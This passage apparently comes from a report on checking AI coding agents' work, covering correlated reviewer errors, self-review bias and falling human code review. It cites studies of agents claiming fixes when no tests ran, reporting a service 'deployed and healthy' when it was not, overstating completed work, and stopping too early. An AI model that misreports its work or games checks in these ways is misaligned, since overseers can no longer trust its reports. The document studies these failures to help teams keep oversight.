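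A patch can also pass by accident. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. When a program asked Django to "flush" its output, meaning to send any waiting text immediately, nothing happened. The official test wrote some text, asked for a flush, wrote more text, and checked that a flush had occurred at some point. A small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, made the code flush after every write, but an explicit request to flush still did nothing. The patch passed all the official checks, including this test. Gao found the fault by clearing the record of earlier flushes just before making the request.

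Some agents do not tamper with tests. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) followed four coding agents through 504 steps of work. They edited test files in 445 of these steps, as expected, because the task asked for new tests. An alarm for every change to a test file would have been almost useless. A narrower search found no added instruction to skip a test, and no case in which the code passed the agent's version of the tests but failed the originals. This suggests that test tampering depends on the agent and the task.

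As a simple precaution, a team can also keep a copy of the original tests that the agent can't edit and have CI run that copy. This exposes a rewritten instalment test, but it would not have exposed the memorised compiler or the misplaced flush. For those, the team needs tests that the agent has not seen.

### Reports of checks that did not run

Gao also found that an agent running on Devstral Small 2, a small open model, claimed a fix although neither of the two requested test suites had run a single test. The agent's edit had broken a function that the test program uses at startup. This is only one case, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

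*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents make false or unsupported claims about their work. The researchers randomly sampled sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and agents, and compared one report from each session with the record of the agent's commands and their results. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. One researcher labelled the reports and another checked the labels.

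Claims about checks that never ran are probably a small part of that 37%. The researchers separately classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, while 6% misreported the result of a check. In one case, an agent tested a plugin with an imitation of its host program, and the test succeeded in 19 milliseconds. The agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. Users had noticed all 339 claims, so the mix may be different among false claims that nobody notices.

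False reports also take time to sort out. After a user challenged one, sorting it out took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6 minutes). These figures leave out the time users spent reading and thinking.

In one case, an agent pushed a fix to a live system and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but for an older version. Later checks showed that the old version was still running and the new build had not yet started.

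That account comes from conversation logs that researchers examined, not from an incident report by the organisation that ran the service. The healthcare platform's own records, which Ferris and Bonilla examined, document related failures in its monitoring:

- Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- One audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
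- Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If 10 of 100 checks never ran and 88 of the other 90 passed, this method would give 98% instead of 88%.
- A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform's operations.

These were faults in the checks, not false closing messages from an agent. But like a developer who reads "all tests passed", the operator had a reassuring result that did not show what she needed to know.

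A clean rerun in CI exposes many such reports because it happens on a machine the agent has not used. The rerun will usually fail if the code crashes at startup or needs a file that exists only on the agent's machine. The team should also record how many tests ran and treat a missing result as a failure, because otherwise a run with no tests could count as a pass.

CI would not have helped with the report about the live system, because the new code might pass every test while the old code kept serving customers. A person or a fixed automated check has to query the running service for its version.

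### Stopping too early

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses "premature handoff" for an agent that stops before it has gathered enough evidence or tried to recover from an error. In an extreme example from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent running on Qwen3.7-max stopped a research task after about 65 seconds, when it had written down a hypothesis but had not run any code. A user would notice that at once, but a premature handoff is harder to notice when most of the work is done and the agent's own tests pass.

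Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, studied what happens when nobody notices an agent's mistakes. They took 280 stretches of history from 140 real Python projects and turned each stretch into a chain of 20 requests. The agent received the requests one at a time, each in a new conversation, and worked on the code it had left after the previous request. After each request, the researchers ran hidden tests based on the project developers' own tests, but did not tell the agent the results.

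The ten models completed between 66% and 84% of the individual requests. On average, they finished 51% of the chains with every hidden test passing. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, finishing 67% of chains, and GPT-6 Astra finished 53%. A request was about twice as likely to fail when the code it built on already contained a mistake, and the agents later got only 14% to 33% of the failed tests to pass.

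The agents generally stopped once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance that the agents had missed something. The agents were no better at judging finished code when they did not know who wrote it. Their verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The benchmark is harsher than most teams' working conditions, because the agents had no CI results and no memory of earlier requests. Some failures may also reflect unclear requests. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the requests from the hidden tests, and when two models tried each one on the developers' own code, they solved 78% between them. The researchers checked the remaining requests for behaviour that the tests required but the requests didn't mention. They rewrote some and kept others that they judged hard but fair.

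Still, unclear requests can't explain why the same request failed more often after an earlier mistake. If agents work overnight on the invented shop and miss a payment method in the first task, that mistake could spoil several later tasks before anyone reads a report.

### How much running the tests helps

Agents should still run tests. In the invoice example, the old instalment test showed the agent that its first repair was wrong, and the agent corrected it before anyone else saw it.

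Cuadron and Gupta tested whether agents do better when something other than the agent tells them their work has failed. When a request failed its hidden tests, they told the agent that verification had failed and let it try one repair. The average share of chains of requests completed rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 percentage points depending on the model. Once repaired, a mistake no longer harmed later requests. But the extra repairs sometimes broke other things, and the share of chains in which a previously passing test failed at some point rose by 3 to 9 points.

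Agents' own tests are also useful, at least for deciding when to stop. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), researchers asked an agent whether to submit its patch when its own test first passed. It said yes in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it carried on, the patch already passed the hidden tests. A simple rule that ended the run based on the number of passing tests cut costs by 54% in one setup and lowered the success rate by 2.8 points. Having another copy of the same model judge when the patch was ready cut costs by only 33% and lowered the success rate by 2.3 points.

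Agents can stop too late as well as too early. *Termination Lag* (2026) cites research showing that an agent can write a correct fix and then lose it through later edits.

These results don't really conflict with those of Cuadron and Gupta. When an agent's own test passes, that is a fairly good sign that more work will add little, but a poor guarantee that the work is correct. Among the patches that agents kept working on, 28% to 39% were failing the hidden tests when the agent's own test first passed. A team could use the agent's tests to decide when to end a run, and separate tests to decide whether to merge.

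The team also has to decide how much to tell the agent when those separate tests fail. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their mistakes when told only that something had failed, and between a quarter and a half when the message named the failing test. But the name also gives the agent a clue to what the test checks, so a team that often names failing tests will need fresh tests for the final decision, as with StrongDM's scenarios.

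## Whether a second agent gives independent review

A team that does not trust an agent's report on its own work can have an agent review the change, but the reviewer is often the agent that wrote the code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey by the engineering publication LeadDev in which 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote. LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the questionnaire. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if teams worry about agents checking their own work.

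The 47% probably covers several practices. One engineer may ask an agent to reread its change in the same session, while another may have the same agent review the change in a new conversation. Both engineers could answer yes, but the review in the new conversation is more independent.

### What each arrangement removes

By the time an agent finishes a change, its prompt holds the whole conversation, including its early guesses, its plan and its reasons for ignoring certain cases. Starting the reviewer without this conversation keeps it from influencing the review. Running the reviewer on a different model also avoids the mistakes that the first agent's model tends to make.

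| Who reviews | Without the author's context? | Without the author's model? | In the invoice fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same session | No | No | The agent rereads its own change |
| A fresh session of the same model | Yes | No | A new session receives only the issue and the changed lines |
| A different model | Yes, unless the team passes on the conversation | Yes | Another company's model receives the same material |
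| Several models that answer separately | Yes | Yes, for those that differ from the author's | Three models each judge the fix without seeing the other answers |

The last arrangement also stops one reviewer's opinion from influencing the next. But none of the four arrangements removes a mistake in the issue. If the billing manager forgot to mention refunds, every reviewer would check the code against the same incomplete description.

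### How often two reviewers miss the same defect

Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the shares of defects that two reviewers miss, and *r* the correlation between their misses. If *r* is 0, knowing what one reviewer missed is no help in predicting what the other missed. If it is 1, they miss exactly the same defects. The share that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

The first term is the overlap we would expect by coincidence, and the second is the extra overlap due to shared weaknesses. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of defects:

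| Correlation of misses | Both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

If two agents each miss 20% of defects, a team that multiplied the two rates would expect 4% of defects to get past both. If the agents' misses had a correlation of 0.5, 12% would get through.

The team could reduce this 12% with a second reviewer that is either more different from the first or more accurate. Both reviewers would miss 8% if the second still missed 20% but the correlation fell to 0.25, or if the correlation stayed at 0.5 but the second missed only 10%. A lower joint miss rate therefore doesn't show that the reviewers are more independent.

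### Programs written separately that fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs the programs in parallel and uses the majority's output. This works best if the programs fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

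The programs were very reliable individually, and 23 of them passed more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, several students forgot that the angle at the middle point is then 180 degrees rather than zero. Knight and Leveson blamed such faults on the difficulty of the geometry rather than on ambiguities in the specification, which an earlier experiment had already exposed.

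*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with agents, using different agent products, models and programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if their failures were independent. Many programs made the same mistake: they drew a circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle enclosing them.

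Using a different agent product often did not help. In 158 pairs of programs from different products, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs, which is a correlation of 1.

Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each. Voting therefore protects well against one unusually bad author, but much less against a mistake that most authors make.

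Writing a program and reviewing one are different tasks, so these correlations don't measure how often two reviewers will miss the same defect. They do show that working separately is not enough to make errors independent.

### A fresh session of the same model

Starting a fresh session is the easiest change because it doesn't require a second supplier. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps. Models wrote patches for real software issues and rated each patch's correctness from 0 to 10, either in the same conversation or in a new one where the user supplied the patch.

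In a new conversation, the model would rate a patch that passed the project's tests higher than one that failed about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its patch in the next turn of the original conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. Ratings rose mainly for the failing patches, which are the ones a reviewer needs to catch.

Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference by itself, so telling the agent, in the same conversation, to imagine that a stranger wrote the change probably won't fix the problem.

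The 99% figure is unlikely to hold for harder judgments. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but even the newer agents in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment did little better than chance when judging finished code. A new conversation can remove one bias, but it doesn't give the reviewer the skill to find a subtle mistake.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a much smaller benefit. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. Song scored reviewers with F1, a measure from 0% to 100% that rewards finding the planted errors and penalises reporting anything else. Claude scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second round of review in the original session lowered the score to 21.7%.

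One reason for the weaker result may be that Claude planted the errors in separate sessions. The session that wrote the work hadn't made those mistakes, so it had no earlier decision to defend. Khullar and colleagues' experiment is closer to what happens when a team's agent reviews its own fix.

A reviewer in a fresh session can also lack information it needs. Song's fresh reviewer saw only the finished work, not the request that led to it. A reviewer given only the code for the invoice fix could find a crash or a missing check, but it would lack the requirement that a customer who presses the payment button twice should get one invoice. The team should start a new session but include the issue and the acceptance criteria. It could leave out the executing agent's explanation of why its change is correct, at least until the reviewer has made its own assessment.

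### A different model

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options.

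Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and also finds that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. Kim and colleagues show how this can happen when a judge uses its own answers as the standard. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

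A pair of better reviewers can still let fewer defects through, even if their misses are more correlated. Suppose two stronger reviewers each miss 10% of defects and the correlation between their misses rises to 0.8. Together they would miss 8.2% of defects, compared with 12% in the earlier example. But the second reviewer would catch only 18% of what the first missed, so a team might reasonably ask whether the second review is worth paying for.

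Song measured the overlap in reviews directly. In the main comparison, a fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 planted errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, given the same material, found 64. Both reviewers missed the same 65 errors. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 54 in common. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.31 for these counts. GPT-5.4 found 35 of the 56 errors Claude found, but only 29 of the 94 Claude missed.

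Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh Claude sessions found 42.7%. This may be because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer for this material, rather than because the pair used different models. GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude sessions together. On the 29 pieces of work where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

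The figures also depend on which runs Song paired. Claude's three fresh runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison uses the best of them. Song also used a program to match reports to planted errors and did not check the matches by hand.

A different model has its own gaps in knowledge. Of the 1,995 reports from other models that matched no planted error, Song attributed 187 to such gaps, most often because the reviewer said a real feature or tool did not exist. On code alone, the fresh Claude session scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4, but all the other models did better than Claude on tutorials. Each comparison rests on ten pieces of work, which is too few to justify a team's choice of code reviewer.

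Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested whether review makes code more correct. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in Codex, each solved 116 programming problems, then reviewed their own and each other's solutions. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a final program, either the original or a new version. Hidden tests then produced these pass rates:

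| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

Claude's reviews improved GPT-5.5's results, repairing 26 failures and breaking five working solutions. GPT-5.5's reviews made Claude's results worse, repairing three failures and breaking 13 working solutions. Both mixed pairs should have improved on the writer's first version if using a different model as reviewer was what mattered most. Even with Claude as reviewer, GPT-5.5's work passed slightly less often than Claude's unreviewed work. The most likely explanation is that Claude was better at these problems, since the reviewer had the full problem statement and could solve the problem again.

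The design also made bad reviews more harmful than necessary. A false alarm from a reviewer that only comments can waste someone's time, but it can break working code only if a person or another agent acts on it. Xiang and colleagues suggest first asking the reviewer whether any change is necessary. A team could also require a test that fails on the original code before accepting a reviewer's repair.

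The problems were self-contained puzzles, so the results may not carry over to changes in a large codebase. Newer versions of both models might also reverse the ranking. A team choosing a reviewer would learn more from testing the candidates on defects from its own past changes than from knowing that the models come from different companies.

### Several models that answer separately

Adding more models does not help much if the team decides by majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the correct answer often lost the vote.

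The results for code are somewhat better. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems. Combining five solutions by majority vote raised the share of completely correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. With several solutions from one model, that figure was less than 30%.

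When models reviewing software disagree, the team can check the minority's reasons instead of following the majority. If two models approve the invoice fix and a third reports that bank transfers still produce two invoices, a developer can make a test payment by bank transfer. If the test does produce two invoices, that objection outweighs both approvals. But someone has to investigate the incorrect objections too. In Song's experiment, on average over 70% of GPT-5.4's reports matched no planted error. Some may have been other real defects, but a developer would have had to check.

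### Danjou's case for many unreliable reviewers

In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, the software engineer Julien Danjou says he has not read a full pull request line by line in weeks. Instead, he runs a group of reviewing agents on every change and relies on the large number of objections they raise. Each agent is told to look for a different kind of problem, such as poor error handling or security flaws.

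Danjou accepts that these agents share a model and therefore share blind spots, but he argues that reviewing is easier than writing because a reviewer only has to point to one thing worth a second look, while an author has to get everything right at once. With enough reviewers, at least one is more likely to notice a real problem, even if none is reliable alone.

Adding reviewers that use the same model helps only with defects that the model can sometimes detect. Suppose each reviewer catches 30% of defects. If ten reviewers worked independently, only 2.8% of defects would get past all of them. Suppose instead that the model can never detect a quarter of the defects and that each reviewer has a 40% chance of catching any of the others. Each reviewer still catches 30% overall, but about 25% of defects would get past all ten, and another hundred reviewers would hardly change that.

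Danjou's real protection therefore comes from the fixed checks he puts behind the agents, which he wrote or read himself, and from his own final review. There he considers what the company knows but never wrote down, such as the customer who left because of an earlier version of the feature. He concedes that he can't prove his agents catch more than he would alone, but says nobody could measure human code review well either. That is a fair reason not to demand perfection from agents, but it doesn't show how many reviewers are worth running.

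Danjou's final pass would suit the invoice fix, because the billing manager knew the missing requirement. It would probably help less with a rare timing fault that every agent missed, since he no longer looks for bugs line by line. His fixed checks would have to catch that fault.

The same gap could appear in teams that mainly read their review tools' reports. In the LeadDev survey, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This check removes false alarms but cannot reveal a defect that no tool flagged. Many teams still have another safeguard, since 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-written code before it merges.

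Kerner also reports whom respondents would hold accountable for how a change behaves in production if one agent wrote it, another reviewed it and an automated system merged it. Almost half (48%) chose the person who requested the change, and 14% chose the person who approved it. The requester might then have to answer for a defect missed in a review they never saw.

### The healthcare platform's reviewers

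The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's case study had to rely on reviewing agents because she could not judge the code herself. A separate agent reviewed each change, and she could order wider audits by new agents that had not seen the development conversation. These reviewers lacked the context of the agent that wrote the code, but they may have shared its blind spots because Anthropic's Claude models did the building, the reviews and the audits.

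For difficult decisions, she could also consult a "council" of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each model received the same brief and, without seeing the others' answers, returned a recommendation, its reasons and the risks. She did not have to follow the majority.

The agents had plenty of influence, but she kept the decisions that would last or affect the running business:

| What agents did | What the operator decided |
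|---|---|
| Proposed how to build a feature | Whether to approve or revise the approach |
| Audited wider parts of the system | When to order an audit |
| Gave separate answers in the council | Which advice to follow |
| Proposed lessons from each session | Which lessons to keep for later sessions |
| Built and reviewed a change | Whether it reached production |

The agent began every new session by reading a project rulebook, which helped it avoid repeating mistakes. When someone confirmed a fault, the agent repaired it, searched for similar ones and, where appropriate, added a test. A wrong lesson in the rulebook could have misled the author and many later sessions, which is a good reason for a person to approve each lesson. The agents had no access to production data, no matter how confident a reviewer was.

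Ferris and Bonilla compared the checks that had accumulated this way with four outside sources: two lists of common web security risks, a list of dangerous software weaknesses, and the relevant parts of the US health-privacy rules. Nobody had consulted these sources while building the checks. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items the researchers mapped, or 82%. That is a good result for an operator without software training, but the models may have learned from the same public lists. A matching check could also be faulty, and the researchers do not claim the platform was secure.

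Several checks were faulty. GPT-5.5 rewrote Claude's working solutions, and the monitor disrupted the platform with needless repairs. Both did harm because they could act on their wrong judgments.

Because the report left out missing checks, it could also have shown an improvement when the system was getting worse. Suppose the invented shop runs 200 checks, and 180 pass in the first week. The next week, a test server fails to start, and 25 checks produce no result, including 15 of the 20 that failed the first week.

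| Invented figures | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that should run | 200 | 200 |
| Checks that return a result | 200 | 175 |
| Checks that pass | 180 | 170 |
| Pass rate among returned results | 90% | 97% |
| Pass rate among all checks | 90% | 85% |

Nobody has repaired anything, yet the reported rate rises by seven points because most of the failing checks have disappeared from the total.

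Reviewing agents can disappear in the same way. Fourteen of Song's 540 sessions with other models crashed, timed out or returned something unreadable, and Song at first scored them as reviews that found nothing. This mistake makes the reviewer look worse in an experiment, but in a team's pipeline a review that found nothing normally counts as approval, so the invoice fix could pass even if the reviewer crashed before reading any of it.

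## Whether human review still works at current volumes

Many teams rely on a person to catch what their agents miss. The LeadDev survey suggests that manual review is still common, but it doesn't measure how closely developers read the code or how many faults a close reading would find. Long before agents wrote code, researchers doubted that reviewers find many faults.

### What reviewers found before agents

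In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird found that developers mainly expected review to find defects, but only a small share of review comments concerned defects. Reviewers also suggested clearer code, asked what a change was for and shared knowledge. They struggled most with understanding the change. In 2015, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford published a paper on code review whose title begins *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*.

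McIntosh and colleagues (2014) studied three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, and found that low participation in review was associated with more defects after release.

These findings are compatible. A reviewer who asks why the shop's code stores notification identifiers may make the author think of a case the code misses, even though the comment reports no defect. Low participation may also mean that nobody looks after that part of the program, which would then have more defects regardless of review. In either case, the number of review comments is a poor measure of how many defects review prevents. This matters for the newer studies, which mostly count comments and approvals.

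### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed record of review under heavy AI use comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one unnamed mid-sized business-software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company set no limits on spending on AI tools. The study uses the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

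The researchers measured how each developer's monthly output changed after they began using AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Developers started at different times, which helps separate the effect of the tools from company-wide changes. By the main estimate, developers who used AI as much as they did in April 2026 opened about 1.5 times as many pull requests as they otherwise would have. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start, and two stricter methods gave smaller average effects that were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

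This comparison covers output only. The company has no comparison group for review, so the following figures show what happened to review as output grew, but they can't show how much of it AI caused.

The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

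He and colleagues also distinguish reviews with a written comment from silent approvals, in which a person approves a pull request without writing anything. The share of pull requests with a commented review fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with only a silent approval stayed at about half. Because the total grew so much, the numbers changed quite differently from the shares:

| Human review | Per 100 earlier pull requests | Per 310 later pull requests | Growth |
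|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| None | 11 | 99 | 9 times |

These calculations are rough because they use rounded shares. In total, reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, and the median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout. Most of the extra pull requests got a silent approval or no human review, and silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled.

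A reviewer may read a small, correct change closely and approve it silently because there is nothing to add. About half of the company's pull requests got only a silent approval even before the growth. But GitHub records the same approval when someone clicks the button without reading. He and colleagues don't report how long reviewers spent on each change, so the doubling could mean many more easy changes or much less reading. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, which makes the first explanation less likely.

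Pull requests with a commented review also remained slow. In 2026, the slowest tenth took more than about 73 hours from first commit to merge, compared with about 63 hours before the growth. The company's overall times improved that year because more changes were merged without a commented review.

### Why flat revert rates are only partly reassuring

At the company, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly after so many changes merged without human review. If reviewers had been stopping many serious faults, we would expect that share to rise as the team found and undid faulty changes. The slight fall is fair evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because a wave of badly broken changes would be hard to miss.

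Even if the revert rate stays flat, harm can increase as a team merges more changes. Suppose the invented shop reverts two of every 100 changes it merges. If it goes from merging 100 changes a month to 310, its reverts rise from two a month to about six, and customers may run into each fault before the team removes it. He et al. estimate that reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold with AI use, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold.

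Teams also revert a change only when they notice a fault in it and find the change easier to remove than to repair. Customers who press the button twice still get two bills after the invoice fix, but the shop is better off with it, so someone would write another fix rather than revert it. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than other work at the company, by about 2.6 times. Without the company's list of reported bugs, the researchers can't tell whether developers were clearing old faults or repairing new ones.

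To look for new faults, the researchers checked what pull request authors did in the week after a merge. Authors opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often after a pull request labelled as AI-written than after others, but they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often. Faulty code should lead to extra fixes but not extra features, so these authors were probably just busier. The check is crude because the researchers could not see whether a fix touched the same files, and they did not count repairs by other developers.

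Code that works but that nobody on the team understands may cause no trouble until someone has to change it a year later. The data end ten months after the order to double output, so they may not show such problems.

### What developers say they check

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 about how they check the work. The researchers recruited through social media and Prolific, which pays people to answer surveys. They received 583 submissions and removed those that were incomplete, duplicated, suspiciously fast or otherwise doubtful. Most of the remaining respondents (64%) lived in the United States.

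Of these developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write. Half agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 46% worried that others would hold them responsible for code they did not fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. Yet 52% said they carefully review most or all agent-written code. Some developers may review code carefully and still approve it without fully understanding it.

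The developers surveyed still review agents' code mostly by hand, which is far from working on the loop. 63% compare the output with the requirements, 56% inspect the changed lines, and 53% try to understand the approach. Only 38% reported relying on automated tests or CI, 21% on another developer, and 12% on another AI tool.

Developers who read code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving what agents do while writing it. An agent may ask permission to run a command or open a file of passwords, and the effects may not show up in the changed code. Among the careful code reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing the risks did not seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents,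 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the rest.

People tend to overstate habits they think they should have, so the share who review carefully is probably lower than the reported 52%. The share who approve code they don't fully understand may be higher than the half who admit to it.

### How the result depends on the counting

Public repositories show attention less directly than a survey does, but they don't depend on self-reports. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. They compared early 2024 with October 2025 through June 2026.

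The study identified AI use from traces such as a commit note saying that Claude Code had generated the commit. Many tools leave no such trace, so the 17% of pull requests that had one in the second quarter of 2026 is a minimum for AI use. Some of the remaining pull requests must also contain AI-written code, which could make any difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

When every pull request counts equally, people reviewed those with traces of AI less often, with a median gap of about eight percentage points. The gap disappears when each repository counts in proportion to its number of regular contributors. The figures for June 2026 show the difference:

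| Share with a human review, June 2026 | Every pull request counts equally | Repositories weighted by contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of AI | 71% | 78% |
| No traces found | 79% | 78% |

Suppose five people in one project merge 900 AI-written pull requests and review 60% of them, while 45 people in another merge 100 and review 80%. The review rate is 62% across all 1,000 pull requests, but 78% when each project is weighted by its number of contributors. The gap in the real data therefore seems to come mainly from projects that merge a lot of AI-written code for their size and review less of it. The unweighted rate shows how much AI-written code merges without review, while the weighted rate shows what happens in the projects where most people work.

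A few very active accounts explain more of the fall in human review than traces of AI do. Bodkin and colleagues separated out 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. These accounts' share of merged pull requests rose from about 5% in early 2024 to 15% in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the share of their pull requests that people reviewed fell from about half to 20%. By our calculation from the monthly counts, people reviewed about 76% of all merged pull requests in early 2024 and 68% in June 2026. Without the 42 accounts, the rate was about 77% both times.

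The researchers chose these accounts by volume alone, so some of their work may not be AI-written. Part of the fall comes from repositories that were not active throughout the study. In repositories that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' work in June.

Reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines also fell, to 46% of their early-2024 level for pull requests without traces of AI and to 36% for those with them. Larger pull requests explain much of the drop. The average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 changed lines to about 600 without traces of AI and 770 with them, while comments per pull request fell from about 1.4 to 1.1 in both groups. The line counts include generated files that few people would read, so reviewers' attention has probably fallen less than comments per line suggest.

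*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub received no review from either a person or an agent. But in repositories that also had human-written pull requests in the sample, 29% of the agent-written ones went unreviewed, compared with 35% of the human-written ones. By the paper's counts, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agent-written pull requests in those repositories and 31% of the human-written ones.

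The content of the comments differed, though. About 26% of human comments on the agent-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on the human-written ones. Someone who gives such an instruction may have looked only at a failed check. Duma and colleagues put most other comments in a single category that includes both detailed criticism and "thanks", so we can't tell how thorough the reviews were.

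When people do discuss agents' code, the discussion is slightly longer than for human-written code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 conversations about particular pieces of code in 300 projects. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on agent-written code. This result covers only changes that someone commented on, because silent approvals leave no conversation to analyse.

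Zhong and colleagues also sorted the comments using Bacchelli and Bird's categories. Over 95% of agents' comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects, while people also asked for explanations, discussed tests and shared knowledge. Developers adopted 56.5% of code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from agents. A company that replaces human reviews with automated ones may therefore keep much of the search for defects but lose the explanations that human reviewers ask for.

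Even the direction of change is uncertain. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the opposite of what happened at the company. The 14% is roughly the rate for human-written pull requests. However, in 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

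### Why reviewers might read less closely

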